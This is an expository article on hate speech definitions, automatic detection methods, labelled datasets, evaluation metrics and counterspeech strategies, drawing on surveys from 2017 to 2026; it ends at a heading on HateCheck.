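# Surveys of hate speech detection and the move from detecting hateful content to responding to it

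## Hate speech, its automatic detection and counterspeech

Hate speech is language that attacks or disparages people because of a group trait such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Social media companies, regulators and researchers have to find it among billions of posts, which they train software to do, and then decide what to do with the posts the software finds. Since 2017 computer scientists have published many surveys of the first task, called hate speech detection. From about 2018 a smaller line of research took up the second, particularly counterspeech, meaning written replies that challenge the hate or side with the people it attacks.

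### What counts as hate speech

"Your cooking is a disgrace and so are you" is offensive language, but it has nothing to do with any group the cook belongs to. "Women are too stupid to drive" is hate speech on most definitions, because it attributes an insulting trait to a whole group. Researchers call "Funny how the bicycles started vanishing once that foreign family moved in" implicit hate, because it contains no insult and leaves the reader to supply the stereotype.

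Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, distinguish hate speech from offensive language more precisely. They collected 20 definitions, 18 from research papers, platform rules and official documents and two written by chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Four make up their minimal definition: a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and an attack on characteristics that the writer attributes to the target's group. Content that lacks the fourth element is only offensive language, so hate speech is one kind of offensive language. An optional element covers implicit hate, which is coded language that works through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. If a definition omits this element, the people who apply it have to decide for themselves whether such language counts as hate speech.

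Official definitions of hate speech also differ in what they cover. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. A prosecutor would probably struggle to apply this to the sentence "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", since it insults without calling for anything and names no particular origin.

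The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses a broader definition in *Combating Hate Speech* (2022). It also covers expressions that merely denigrate people, and its open-ended list of characteristics adds language, age, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. The sentence about immigrants clearly falls under this definition. Bulgaria, a member state, reserved the right not to comply with the chapter that contains the definition because its constitutional court had found the term "gender identity" incompatible with Bulgarian law.

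Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, draws the line differently again. Its *Hateful conduct* policy forbids direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of "protected characteristics" such as race, religion or disability. Immigrants are protected only from the most severe tier of attacks, which includes calling them animals or violent criminals. Allegations of "basic criminality" are in the second tier, which does not extend to immigrants, so on the policy's wording the sentence may stay up. The policy's change log shows that an earlier version listed "thieves" in the most severe tier, so the sentence would not always have been allowed.

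Some of this disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. Legislators are defining a crime, so they have reason to set the threshold high. Companies need rules that their moderators can apply across many countries, and researchers need instructions for labelling texts. Some of it also comes from borrowing. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) compared 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, and found that 17 of 30 research papers took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. One team had labelled tweets in Levantine Arabic using an English-language definition that covers gender and sexual orientation, but none of the laws that Korre and colleagues examined from Syria, Jordan and Israel mentions either.

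The choice of definition affects how a dataset is labelled. Korre and colleagues give the example of a sentence that uses an anti-gay slur to attack people with left-wing views. It is hate speech under a definition that covers political opinion and sexual orientation, but not under one that covers neither. They conclude that a definition should suit the country and purpose. Melis and colleagues instead advise against making a list of protected groups the defining test, since such lists vary with law and culture. They prefer a general wording about traits attributed to a group, which works better across countries and cultures but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

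### From a post to an action

When a user reports a post, or a moderator or software picks it out, the post receives a label. The platform can then remove it, demote it so that fewer people see it, answer it, or leave it alone. Researchers call any action at this last stage "hate intervention."

Governments have tried to match the response to the severity of the post. The Council of Europe recommends criminal law only as a last resort for the most serious hate speech, and civil or administrative law for less serious hate speech. For harmful expression that a state cannot legitimately restrict, it recommends counterspeech, education and dialogue. In unclear cases, it suggests that platforms might provisionally rank the post lower in the feed or add context to it.

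Every response to hate speech has a drawback. *Thou Shalt Not Hate* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2018) takes four responses from the legal scholars Citron and Norton: inaction, deletion or suspension, education, and counterspeech. Inaction may suggest to the people under attack that nobody cares about them. Deletion is the most powerful response, but it restricts speech and cannot undo the harm to those who have already read the post.

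Critics accuse the platforms of deleting too much or too little. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the sample, were legal. The publisher campaigns for free expression. Its figures show that moderation removes far more than illegal content, but they cover deleted comments in general and so do not measure how much lawful hate speech disappears. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, believes the large platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech rules. Enforcement also changes with company policy. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content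 and harassment after policy changes* reports that after Meta gave up proactive enforcement of all but its most serious rules, it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018.

### Labelled data, classifiers and their scores

Software learns to label posts from examples that people have labelled. Mathew and colleagues built a dataset of such examples for counterspeech. They collected comments under hateful YouTube videos and had two annotators decide whether each comment opposed the hatred in the video. A third annotator settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 90% of the comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The dataset contains 13,924 labelled comments. Researchers make hate speech datasets in much the same way.

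A classifier is a program that assigns such labels to new texts. Researchers usually train it on part of the dataset and test it on a part it has not seen. With a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text, they can also skip this training and give the model the post, an instruction and perhaps a definition of hate speech. The wording of the definition can change the results.

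Accuracy, the share of posts labeled correctly, is a poor measure here because hate speech is rare. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a program that labels every post harmless is right 95% of the time but finds no hate speech. Researchers therefore report precision and recall. If a classifier flags 60 of those posts and 40 of them are hateful, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A classifier that requires stronger evidence before flagging a post usually has higher precision and lower recall, so fewer harmless posts are removed but more hate speech stays up.

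F1 combines the two into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.73. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 10% scores only 0.18. Many papers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. The classifier in the example scores 0.98 on harmless posts, because so many of them are easy, which gives it a macro-F1 of 0.86. A score of 0.73 in one paper and 0.86 in another may therefore describe identical performance.

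Companies' figures need the same care. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), enforcement precision at the end of the first half of 2026 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, across all policies, not just hate speech. About one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a much better-looking figure: in an earlier quarter, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms. The figures can both be true because the second divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, almost all of which nobody would have considered removing. Neither figure measures recall, so neither shows how much hate speech Meta missed.

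### Counterspeech and its three audiences

Research on hate speech detection aims to determine whether a post is hateful. Researchers who work on responses start from that label and ask what to say and to whom, which even a perfect classifier would not answer.

Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, in *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, define counterspeech as "a direct response to hateful or dangerous speech". The same team notes in *Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* (Wright, Ruths and colleagues, 2017) that almost anyone can practise it, since it needs neither a law nor an institution. Later reviews narrow the definition. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, require that the speech be non-aggressive. Other definitions are broader. A Finnish child welfare organisation, cited in The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit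 on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, counts standing by the target of discrimination as enough. Computing papers often call counterspeech "counter-narrative", though social scientists tend to use that term more broadly. In what follows, counterspeech means a non-aggressive reply that challenges hate speech or supports its targets.

That definition describes what researchers would like people to write. Mathew and colleagues sorted 6,898 real counterspeech comments by type, and the largest category was hostile language, which appeared in 2,741 (about 40%).

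A reply under a hateful public post has up to three kinds of reader, and the person replying may want something different from each. The first is the perpetrator, who wrote the hateful post. The aim is to change their mind or, failing that, to get them to stop. Benesch and colleagues look for an apology, a retraction or a deleted post as signs of success. Deletion is an ambiguous sign, since the perpetrator may carry on under another name.

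Bystanders, who read the exchange without taking part, are usually the larger audience. Chung and colleagues find that counterspeakers write for them more often than for the perpetrator. Counterspeakers hope to persuade readers who have no firm opinion yet, show that the hateful view is not the norm, and encourage others to reply. Benesch and colleagues suspect that effects on bystanders matter more, but they concentrated on perpetrators, partly because an apology is much easier to observe than a change in a silent reader's opinion.

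Counterspeech aims to support the targets of hate speech. A reply can show them that others do not share the perpetrator's attitude, and Chung and colleagues note that this solidarity may also make them less likely to retaliate with abuse of their own.

Counterspeech that serves one aim may not serve another. Wright and colleagues describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the fiercely homophobic Westboro Baptist Church, joined Twitter to spread its views and left the church after long conversations with two people she had met on the platform. Part of the exchange took place in private messages. Privacy may have made her more open to argument, but it also meant that bystanders could not learn from those messages and targets could not take comfort from them. Cases like this cannot show how often counterspeech works, because the team looked for exchanges that ended well and found most of them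 in news reports and other literature.

### The strategies

Most later research starts from the eight strategies listed in the Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), the field study on which Benesch, Ruths and colleagues based their guide. Mathew and colleagues divided one of the eight, tone, into positive and hostile tone, because hostility can drive a speaker to delete a post but is unlikely to calm a conversation. In 2019 a team working with non-governmental organisations (NGOs) dropped the use of images and video from the list and added counter-questions. Chung and colleagues illustrate the strategies by answering one abusive claim in several ways. The table below does the same for the sentence about immigrants and thieves, with new replies.

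| Strategy | Origin | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts | 2016 list | "Immigrants who work here pay tax on their wages, same as you." |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 2016 list | "Last week they were taking all the jobs. Now they don't work. Which is it?" |
| Warning of consequences | 2016 list | "This page is public. Your boss and your customers can read it." |
| Affiliation | 2016 list | "I can barely pay my rent either, so I get the anger. But my neighbours from Ghana didn't cause it." |
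| Denouncing | 2016 list | "Calling millions of people thieves because of where they were born is bigotry." |
| Humour | 2016 list | "An immigrant did take something from me once. She's my dentist." |
| Images or video | 2016 list; often dropped since | A photograph of a hospital night shift, with the caption "Some of the people you mean" |
| Positive tone | Split from "tone" | "I hope things get easier for you. The immigrants I know are kind, and I think you'd like them." |
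| Hostile tone | Split from "tone" | "The only parasite here is you, moron." |
| Counter-question | Added in 2019 | "What happened that made you think so? Do you mean every immigrant?" |

Real replies often mix several of these. The list describes what people do, including things they would do better to avoid. In their guide, Benesch and colleagues recommend warnings, labelling a post as racist or hateful, empathy and affiliation, humour, and images. They discourage hostility, which they observed can entrench the speaker, escalate the exchange and deter others from joining in. These judgements come from a qualitative study of one platform, and the team calls the list neither exhaustive nor definitive.

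More surprisingly, Benesch and colleagues advise against correcting facts. They argue that people with entrenched views tend to fit the new fact to their old conclusion or look for other evidence to support it. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of counterspeech written to order, leaves out factual replies because of this advice. But the objection concerns the original speaker. Benesch and colleagues allow that a correction may help the audience, especially an uninformed one, though they concede that this is hard to prove. The case for leaving out facts is much weaker for someone writing mainly for bystanders.

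Warnings raise a different difficulty, because they can become threats. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, repeat the advice that a warning should never become a threat, yet the sample warning in the review by Chung and colleagues (2023) ends "Police will knock on your door." Wright and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the blog Racists Getting Fired, which contacted the employers of people who had posted racist remarks and demanded their dismissal. Wright and colleagues have no doubt that such campaigns change what their targets say online, but think they may only harden the targets' beliefs.

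## What the surveys of detection cover, from 2017 to 2026

Anyone who wants to respond to hate speech has to detect it first, and computer scientists have written much more about detecting it than about responding to it. In 2017 the field was still small enough for *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* (Schmidt and Wiegand) to introduce it to newcomers in ten pages. By 2026 there were enough reviews of online hate for *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research* (Matthes, Koban and colleagues) to be an umbrella review, a review of other reviews.

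### How researchers make a survey

A narrative survey covers the work its writers consider important, arranged by theme. Schmidt and Wiegand organize theirs by "feature", meaning any property of a post that a program can use as a clue, such as its words, its spelling or its author's record. They don't describe how they searched for papers, so a reader cannot tell which ones they missed or left out.

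Jahan and Oussalah (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Hate Speech Automatic Detection Using Natural Language Processing*, found only a few earlier surveys despite a wide search. They searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library for titles and abstracts that contained "review" or "survey" together with phrases such as "hate speech detection", "sexism detection" and "cyberbullying detection". They left out the word "systematic" so that the search would also find narrative surveys, and they set no limits on date or language. They last ran the search on 30 December 2020. They followed PRISMA, a reporting standard under which authors show how many papers they found and how many they dropped at each stage.

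Search terms matter because researchers have never agreed on a name for the problem. Schmidt and Wiegand list earlier papers on "flames", hostile messages, cyberbullying, insults, profanity, vulgar language and "othering" language, and a search for "hate speech" alone could miss many of these. In *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Das, Dutta and colleagues (2024) used three sets of terms: names for the problem, names for kinds of dataset, and a list of more than twenty languages. A low-resource language is one with little labelled text and few tools, however many people speak it. Their first search had no language restriction and returned mostly papers on English, so they had to search again for the languages they wanted.

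The rules for including papers also shape a survey's results. *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (2024) leaves out work that does not use LLMs or similar models that also handle images and sound, as well as work with a narrow regional or multilingual focus. The stated reason is to keep the scope manageable, not to judge quality. That is reasonable, but it means the number of LLM papers in the survey is not evidence that the field has abandoned older methods.

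Only a systematic review can support a statement such as "a third of studies do this". A narrative survey has more room for explanation and for discussing conflicts between studies. Schmidt and Wiegand, for example, point out that two studies of Instagram reached opposite conclusions about whether hate speech is associated with more comments. A tally of how many papers used comment counts as a feature would not have shown this disagreement.

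The other main surveys deal with different parts of the subject. *A Survey on Automatic Detection of Hate Speech in Text* (Nunes and Fortuna, 2018) covers definitions, algorithms and features. *Hate speech detection* (MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues, 2019) combines a survey with an original experiment. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) and *Resources and benchmark corpora for hate speech detection* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2021) then turned to the labelled examples. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho (2025) review online abuse in general, including grooming and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises the results of the most recent survey, a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy.

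| Survey | Year | What it covers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Wiegand | 2017 | Features, classifiers and data for text | Simple word and character features work reasonably well, but without a shared test set nobody can compare results |
| Nunes and Fortuna | 2018 | Definitions, algorithms and features | Definitions vary between platforms and contexts; the survey offers a unified one |
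| MacAvaney and colleagues | 2019 | Definitions, eight datasets, open-source classifiers, one new classifier | Some classifiers do reasonably well, but none can generalise enough without social context |
| Vidgen and Derczynski | 2020 | Training data for abusive language | Poor training data make poor classifiers ("garbage in, garbage out") |
| Poletto and colleagues | 2021 | Datasets, word lists and benchmarks | The resources are growing in number but uneven |
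| Jahan and Oussalah | 2021 | Ten years of work on text, mainly deep learning | Performance remains well short of satisfactory |
| Das and colleagues | 2024 | Low-resource languages, mainly work since 2017 | Datasets outside English are scarce |
| Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho | 2025 | Many kinds of online abuse, and language models | Language models are changing how people produce abuse as well as how software detects it |
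| Iftikhar and Ayyasamy, as summarised by Vergani | 2026 | 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 | Newer models dominate, but most studies do not fully address implicit hate or fairness |

### From word lists to prompted models

The surveys describe five generations of detection methods, all of which assign a label to a post. The post "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us" is a useful test of each generation because it contains no slur or threat.

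The oldest method flags a post if any of its words appears on a list of hateful terms. Hatebase, a database that MacAvaney and colleagues describe, held derogatory terms in 95 languages. The post about immigrants contains no such terms, so this method misses it. Adding "thieves" to the list would catch it, but would also flag complaints about bicycle thieves. MacAvaney and colleagues expect a list of racial slurs alone to give high precision and low recall, and they expect words like "trash" and "swine" to raise recall but cause too many false alarms. Some early programs used rules as well as lists. Schmidt and Wiegand describe Ellen Spertus's Smokey (1997), which looked for commands such as "Get lost!" and for "you" followed by an insulting noun, and had separate rules for praise and politeness to reduce false alarms.

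The next method replaced the list with a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight. The program counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in the post, ignoring word order (a "bag of words"). It multiplies each count by the word's weight and flags the post if the sum passes a threshold. Training sets the weights so that, as far as possible, the hateful and harmless examples in the labelled data fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The support vector machine (SVM), the most common classifier in the papers that Schmidt and Wiegand read, works this way in its linear form.

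Suppose training gave "immigrants" a weight of 0.9, "thieves" a weight of 0.8 and every other word a weight of 0, with a threshold of 1.5. The post scores 1.7, so the program flags it. The program also flags "Thieves robbed two immigrants last night" and the counterspeech "Calling immigrants thieves is bigotry", because both contain the same two words and get the same score.

Researchers found several partial remedies. They gave short runs of words, called n-grams, their own weights, so that "immigrants are thieves" could count for more than its separate words. They did the same with runs of characters, which helps with deliberate misspellings. For example, "th1eves" matches no word in the vocabulary, but it shares the fragments "eve" and "ves" with the correct spelling. Schmidt and Wiegand cite a systematic comparison in which character n-grams predicted hate speech better than word n-grams.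 Some teams used a grammar parser to check whether the insult described the group. One pair of researchers reported a significant improvement from this in two papers, but the other teams never tested the feature separately.

Rare phrases are also hard to classify. MacAvaney and colleagues note that "yellow people" is probably hate speech, but both words are common in harmless posts, and a classifier that handles all features at once may give the rare combination too little weight. Their own classifier uses a separate SVM for each of five types of feature. Each SVM produces a probability for each of the two labels, and a final SVM combines these ten probabilities into a decision.

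A third generation of systems feeds word vectors into neural networks. A word's vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute beforehand from a large body of unlabelled text, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier trained on posts with "thieves" can then respond to "crooks" even if no labelled example contained it. The simplest way to represent a whole post is to average its word vectors, but Schmidt and Wiegand report that this had only limited success and that vectors computed for the whole passage did much better. Later networks also take account of word order. One system that MacAvaney and colleagues tested passes a window of three words along the post, computes a set of scores at each position and turns them into a probability for each label. It averages the results of ten such networks, which start training from different random settings.

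An ordinary word vector is the same wherever the word appears, which is a serious weakness when the same word can be a slur or a self-description. MacAvaney and colleagues give the example of a gay man praising the casting of "an openly queer actor", a kind of use that an SVM-based classifier still tended to get wrong. In a transformer, the type of network behind models such as Google's BERT (2018), each word's vector depends on the words around it. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding a small classifying layer and continuing the training on labelled posts. The resulting model takes the text of a post and outputs a probability for each label. In principle it can distinguish the post about immigrants from the reply that calls it bigotry, but it needs suitable examples to do so reliably.

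MacAvaney and colleagues ran several of these methods on four datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 of the two best on each.

| Dataset | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront | BERT, 0.820 | Combined SVM, 0.803 |
| Aggressive comments on Facebook | Combined SVM, 0.537 | BERT, 0.523 |
| Tweets containing terms from Hatebase | Ten-network ensemble, 0.912 | BERT, 0.892 |
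| Tweets about women and immigrants | Ten-network ensemble, 0.748 | BERT, 0.745 |

The two best methods are never more than about 0.02 apart on a dataset, while the best score ranges from 0.54 to 0.91 depending on the dataset. The tasks have different labels, which accounts for some of that range. Still, in 2019, switching to an easier dataset would have raised a score far more than switching to a newer model.

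MacAvaney and colleagues preferred their SVM, partly because users who appeal against a removal may need to know why it happened. Researchers can list the features an SVM weights most heavily, which on the Stormfront data included "invasion", "violence" and fragments of words for ethnic groups. When the team examined why BERT had wrongly flagged one forum post, the model's internal weights fell mainly on the word "we", which did not explain the error.

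The fifth generation is the prompted LLM, which takes a post and an instruction and returns text. The text may be a single word or a label with an explanation, and a short program converts it to a label. Researchers call the method zero-shot if the instruction contains no examples. Zero-shot prompting needs no labelled training data, but people still have to label posts to measure its accuracy.

Some hate speech only makes sense to a reader who knows the stereotype behind it. To detect it, Iftikhar and Ayyasamy recommend "knowledge-augmented" LLMs, which combine a language model with a structured store of facts. Schmidt and Wiegand describe an earlier system of this kind, from 2012, that could work out why telling a boy to put on a wig and lipstick might be an insult. Its developers added about 200 hand-written statements, such as that girls use lipstick, to a general database of common-sense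 facts. The system then measured how close a post came to "negative" and to the gender opposite to that of the person addressed. It covered only anti-LGBT bullying, and every new kind of hate would have needed its own hand-written statements. Schmidt and Wiegand knew of no other attempt and suspected that the manual work was the reason. According to Vergani, six of the 56 studies in the 2026 review used knowledge-augmented LLMs, all of them from 2024 or 2025.

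Programs can also use information about the person who wrote the post. Schmidt and Wiegand consider a user's record a potentially strong clue, since someone who has posted hate speech before may well do so again. But MacAvaney and colleagues warn that a detector relying on this record may flag harmless posts by people who have posted hate speech before and miss hateful posts by people who haven't. Users who know about it may also become afraid to post. Outside researchers can rarely measure these risks because privacy concerns keep much of the user information from them.

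### Where the labelled posts come from

All of these methods need labelled posts, if only for testing, and random sampling is an inefficient way to get them. If one post in a thousand is hateful, researchers have to read about a million posts to find a thousand hateful ones. Many teams therefore search where they expect to find hate speech, and how they search affects what kind they find.

MacAvaney and colleagues describe how Davidson and colleagues (2017) built a widely used dataset. Davidson's team searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, which led them to about 33,000 users, and collected those users' tweets, about 85 million in all. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term. Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, sorted the sample into hate speech (5%), offensive language (76%) and neither. If the crowdworkers were right, a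 program that flagged every tweet with a Hatebase term would have had a precision of about 5% on these users' tweets. MacAvaney and colleagues expect high precision from a list of slurs, but Hatebase's list is presumably much broader.

Waseem and Hovy (2016) started with about 136,000 tweets that contained slurs or terms related to religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They labelled 16,914 of them, 12% as racist and 20% as sexist, which are far higher shares than an ordinary sample of Twitter would contain. Schmidt and Wiegand point out that this approach skews the data toward the search topic. A search on Islam and terrorism, for example, finds plenty of hate speech, but most of it is against Muslims.

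These choices carry over into other studies because researchers reuse the data. *Divided by discipline?*, a systematic review of research on online sexism and misogyny, counts 14 publications that used the dataset by Waseem and Hovy or a second one by Waseem. MacAvaney and colleagues found that most public datasets came from Twitter because its rules on data use were more lenient than those of other platforms. Tweets are short and often lack the surrounding discussion that might clarify their meaning.

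A classifier can score well on such data for the wrong reasons. If most of the posts in a dataset that mention Muslims are hateful, the classifier may learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate and go on to flag greetings for a Muslim holiday. *Language and context in cyberbullying research*, a review of work from 2010 to 2025, warns that high accuracy within one dataset may reflect such verbal shortcuts. It also reports that models can misclassify minority language, mentions of identity, quotations, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and counterspeech. Misclassified counterspeech is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to fight hate with replies, because a platform that relied on the detector might remove the reply along with the post.

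It also matters who does the labelling. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and had a gender studies student review the result. For the second dataset, Waseem took new tweets from the same pool of 136,000 and recruited feminists and anti-racism activists alongside crowdworkers. In that dataset, 84% of the tweets were labelled neither racist nor sexist, compared with 68% in the first. The tweets were different, so the annotators may not be the cause, but the gap is large for two samples from one pool. Schmidt and Wiegand cite a direct comparison of crowdworkers and experts, which found large differences in agreement.

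Annotators also often disagree with one another. Ross and colleagues (2016) collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.29. Giving annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct did not solve the problem, and their labels correlated strongly with their personal opinions about the tweets. The people who labelled counterspeech for Mathew and colleagues agreed much more closely. The two studies did not use identical measures, but it seems easier to judge whether a comment opposes a hateful video than whether a tweet is hateful.

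Davidson and colleagues dropped tweets on which the annotators agreed too little. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably removes the ambiguous posts that moderators find hardest, so scores on the remaining tweets may overstate how well the classifier performs.

Some apparent classifier errors are errors in the labels. MacAvaney and colleagues reviewed the mistakes their SVM made on the Stormfront sentences. Of the sentences labelled hateful that it missed, 41% could only be recognised as hateful from the surrounding text, 7% were implicit hate, and 17% had a label the team disagreed with. Of the sentences labelled harmless that it flagged, 10% had a label the team disagreed with, and another 16% were aggressive but did not meet the definition of hate speech. A classifier that gave the disputed sentences the labels the team preferred would have been scored as wrong on them.

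English dominates the research these surveys cover. In 2017 Schmidt and Wiegand knew of significant research on only two other languages, Dutch and German. They suspected that methods developed on English might not transfer, since people from different cultures take offence at different things. Of the eight datasets that MacAvaney and colleagues listed two years later, five are in English, two combine English with Hindi or Spanish, and one consists of 541 German tweets. *Divided by discipline?* counts 36 publications that used English data. Gufu, Mbogho and Ombui, in *Machine learning approaches for detecting hate speech in African languages*, found little research on these languages, of which there are more than 2,000. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, report that systems built for one language often miss implicit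 hate and culturally specific expressions in other languages and in posts that mix languages.

Datasets may apply labels differently, whether they are in different languages or the same one. Das and colleagues note that one study may label a post as hate speech while another labels it as abusive language. A classifier trained on both would learn from contradictory labels.

### What the 2026 review counted

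Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's survey is the only one in the table that assessed whether the studies themselves dealt with such problems. It rated each of its 56 studies against ten quality criteria. By Vergani's account, 31 studies (55.4%) used transformers or LLMs, and only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate. Twenty (35.7%) included a full analysis of fairness or bias, which would show, for example, whether a detector makes more mistakes on posts about certain groups. Twenty-five (44.6%) gave some information on the computing resources required. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report a fairness evaluation as earlier ones.

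The 55.4% probably understates how far researchers have moved to newer models, because the period starts in 2017, before BERT existed, and the earliest studies had little chance of using a pretrained transformer. The figure also combines fine-tuned transformers with prompted LLMs, although fine-tuning needs thousands of labelled posts and prompting may need none.

The figures for implicit hate and fairness depend on what the reviewers accepted as "fully" addressing or reporting something, and other reviewers might have judged differently. They also measure whether studies examined these issues, not how well the detectors performed. A study that tested its detector thoroughly on coded language and found that it failed would still count towards the 30.4%, and a study could report fairness fully while showing that its detector is unfair. The figures do show that about two thirds of these studies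 do not give readers enough information to judge who would be harmed by the detector's mistakes.

Even a very careful survey can cover only published research, so it will miss a platform's own detector unless somebody has written a paper about it. Papers that introduce a classifier usually report that it beats earlier ones, and failed attempts rarely appear, so the literature probably looks more successful than the work behind it. Surveys also go out of date quickly. Jahan and Oussalah finished their search for earlier reviews in December 2020, and a review of studies up to 2025 doesn't cover models released in 2026.

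Survey authors also cannot simply average the scores they collect. One paper reported a macro-F1 of 0.94 on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, above the 0.912 that MacAvaney and colleagues obtained with their best method. But it had merged hate speech and offensive language into one category, which removes the hardest part of the task, telling the two apart. Schmidt and Wiegand asked for a common benchmark in 2017 to make such comparisons meaningful, and *Language and context in cyberbullying research* still finds datasets, labels and metrics too inconsistent for direct comparison.

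Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them cover the same papers and datasets. If five surveys conclude that implicit hate is difficult to detect, they may all be relying on the same few experiments. A high score on a dataset also does not show how well a detector would work on ordinary posts, a question Yin and Zubiaga examined in a separate review.

### What the surveys say about action after detection

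The early surveys contain very little on what to do with a flagged post. Schmidt and Wiegand include a short section on using detection to anticipate racial violence or terrorist attacks. A sudden rise in hateful posts might warn the authorities, who could then try to prevent the violence. Schmidt and Wiegand also cite research showing that online hate is most likely in the first hours after a terrorist attack. The section treats the posts as a warning signal and gives no role to the people who read them, including those they attack.

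Schmidt and Wiegand come closer to the subject of replies when they discuss the people involved in bullying. One team had trained software to assign these people roles, including bully, victim, defender and bystander. The survey treats the roles only as something for software to predict and doesn't address the natural next question of whether victims were better off when a defender stepped in.

MacAvaney and colleagues expect detectors to help platforms remove hate speech, or at least to pick out the posts that human moderators should look at first. They worry that users will evade detection. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, platforms removed the suspect's hateful posts and set up rules to block copies, and users got round the rules by posting the text as images. Software can read text in images, but MacAvaney and colleagues expect the contest between platforms and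 these users to continue indefinitely.

Later work is broader. Kiritchenko and colleagues surveyed the field from the standpoint of ethics and human rights. *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* divides the research on each form of hate speech into detection, explanation, debiasing and counter-speech. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity cover both detecting hate speech and generating replies in a single practical guide.

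## Tests of detectors on benchmarks and on ordinary posts

When researchers test a detector on the unused part of its own dataset, the test posts come from the same searches and annotators as the training posts, so the test measures only how well the detector handles similar posts. A platform has to run its detector on everything its users write. To get closer to that situation, researchers have tested detectors on other teams' datasets, on sentences written to expose particular mistakes, and on random samples of ordinary posts, where detectors do by far the worst.

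### Testing on another team's dataset

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies that trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. Every kind of model did worse on the unfamiliar data. Two neural networks, each among the best of its time, lost roughly 30 points of macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. The developers of one had also mistakenly computed its features from the training and test posts together, which gave it information about the test in advance. BERT lost between 2 and 30 points, depending on the datasets, but its losses are hard to compare with those of other models because the studies rarely used the same datasets. On some pairs of datasets, an older SVM beat BERT.

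Part of the loss comes from quirks in how the data were collected. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by learning how those two people write. "Football" and "announcer" are also among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in this dataset, presumably because of sexist remarks about sports commentators.

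Another part comes from labels that mean different things. The guidelines behind Waseem and Hovy's data treat a racist or sexist slur as enough to mark a post, while Davidson's team told annotators that no single word was enough. The HatEval dataset counts only hate against women and immigrants. A detector that has learned one of these rules will lose points under another, which does not necessarily mean it fails to recognise hate. Yin and Zubiaga report that models transfer better on broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" than on hate speech, where definitions differ more.

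The remaining causes would make a detector less accurate under any definition. Some users disguise words, or use innocent words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code for a group. In one comparison of several models, rare or unknown words appeared in 43% of the abusive tweets that the models missed. Implicit hate is even harder to detect. On a dataset that labels it separately, the best model found about 10% of the implicitly abusive posts and 51% of the explicitly abusive ones.

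Further training on abusive text helps a little. Two teams that tried it gained from less than 1 to 4 points of macro-F1, and one of them needed 18 days of computing.

### HateCheck

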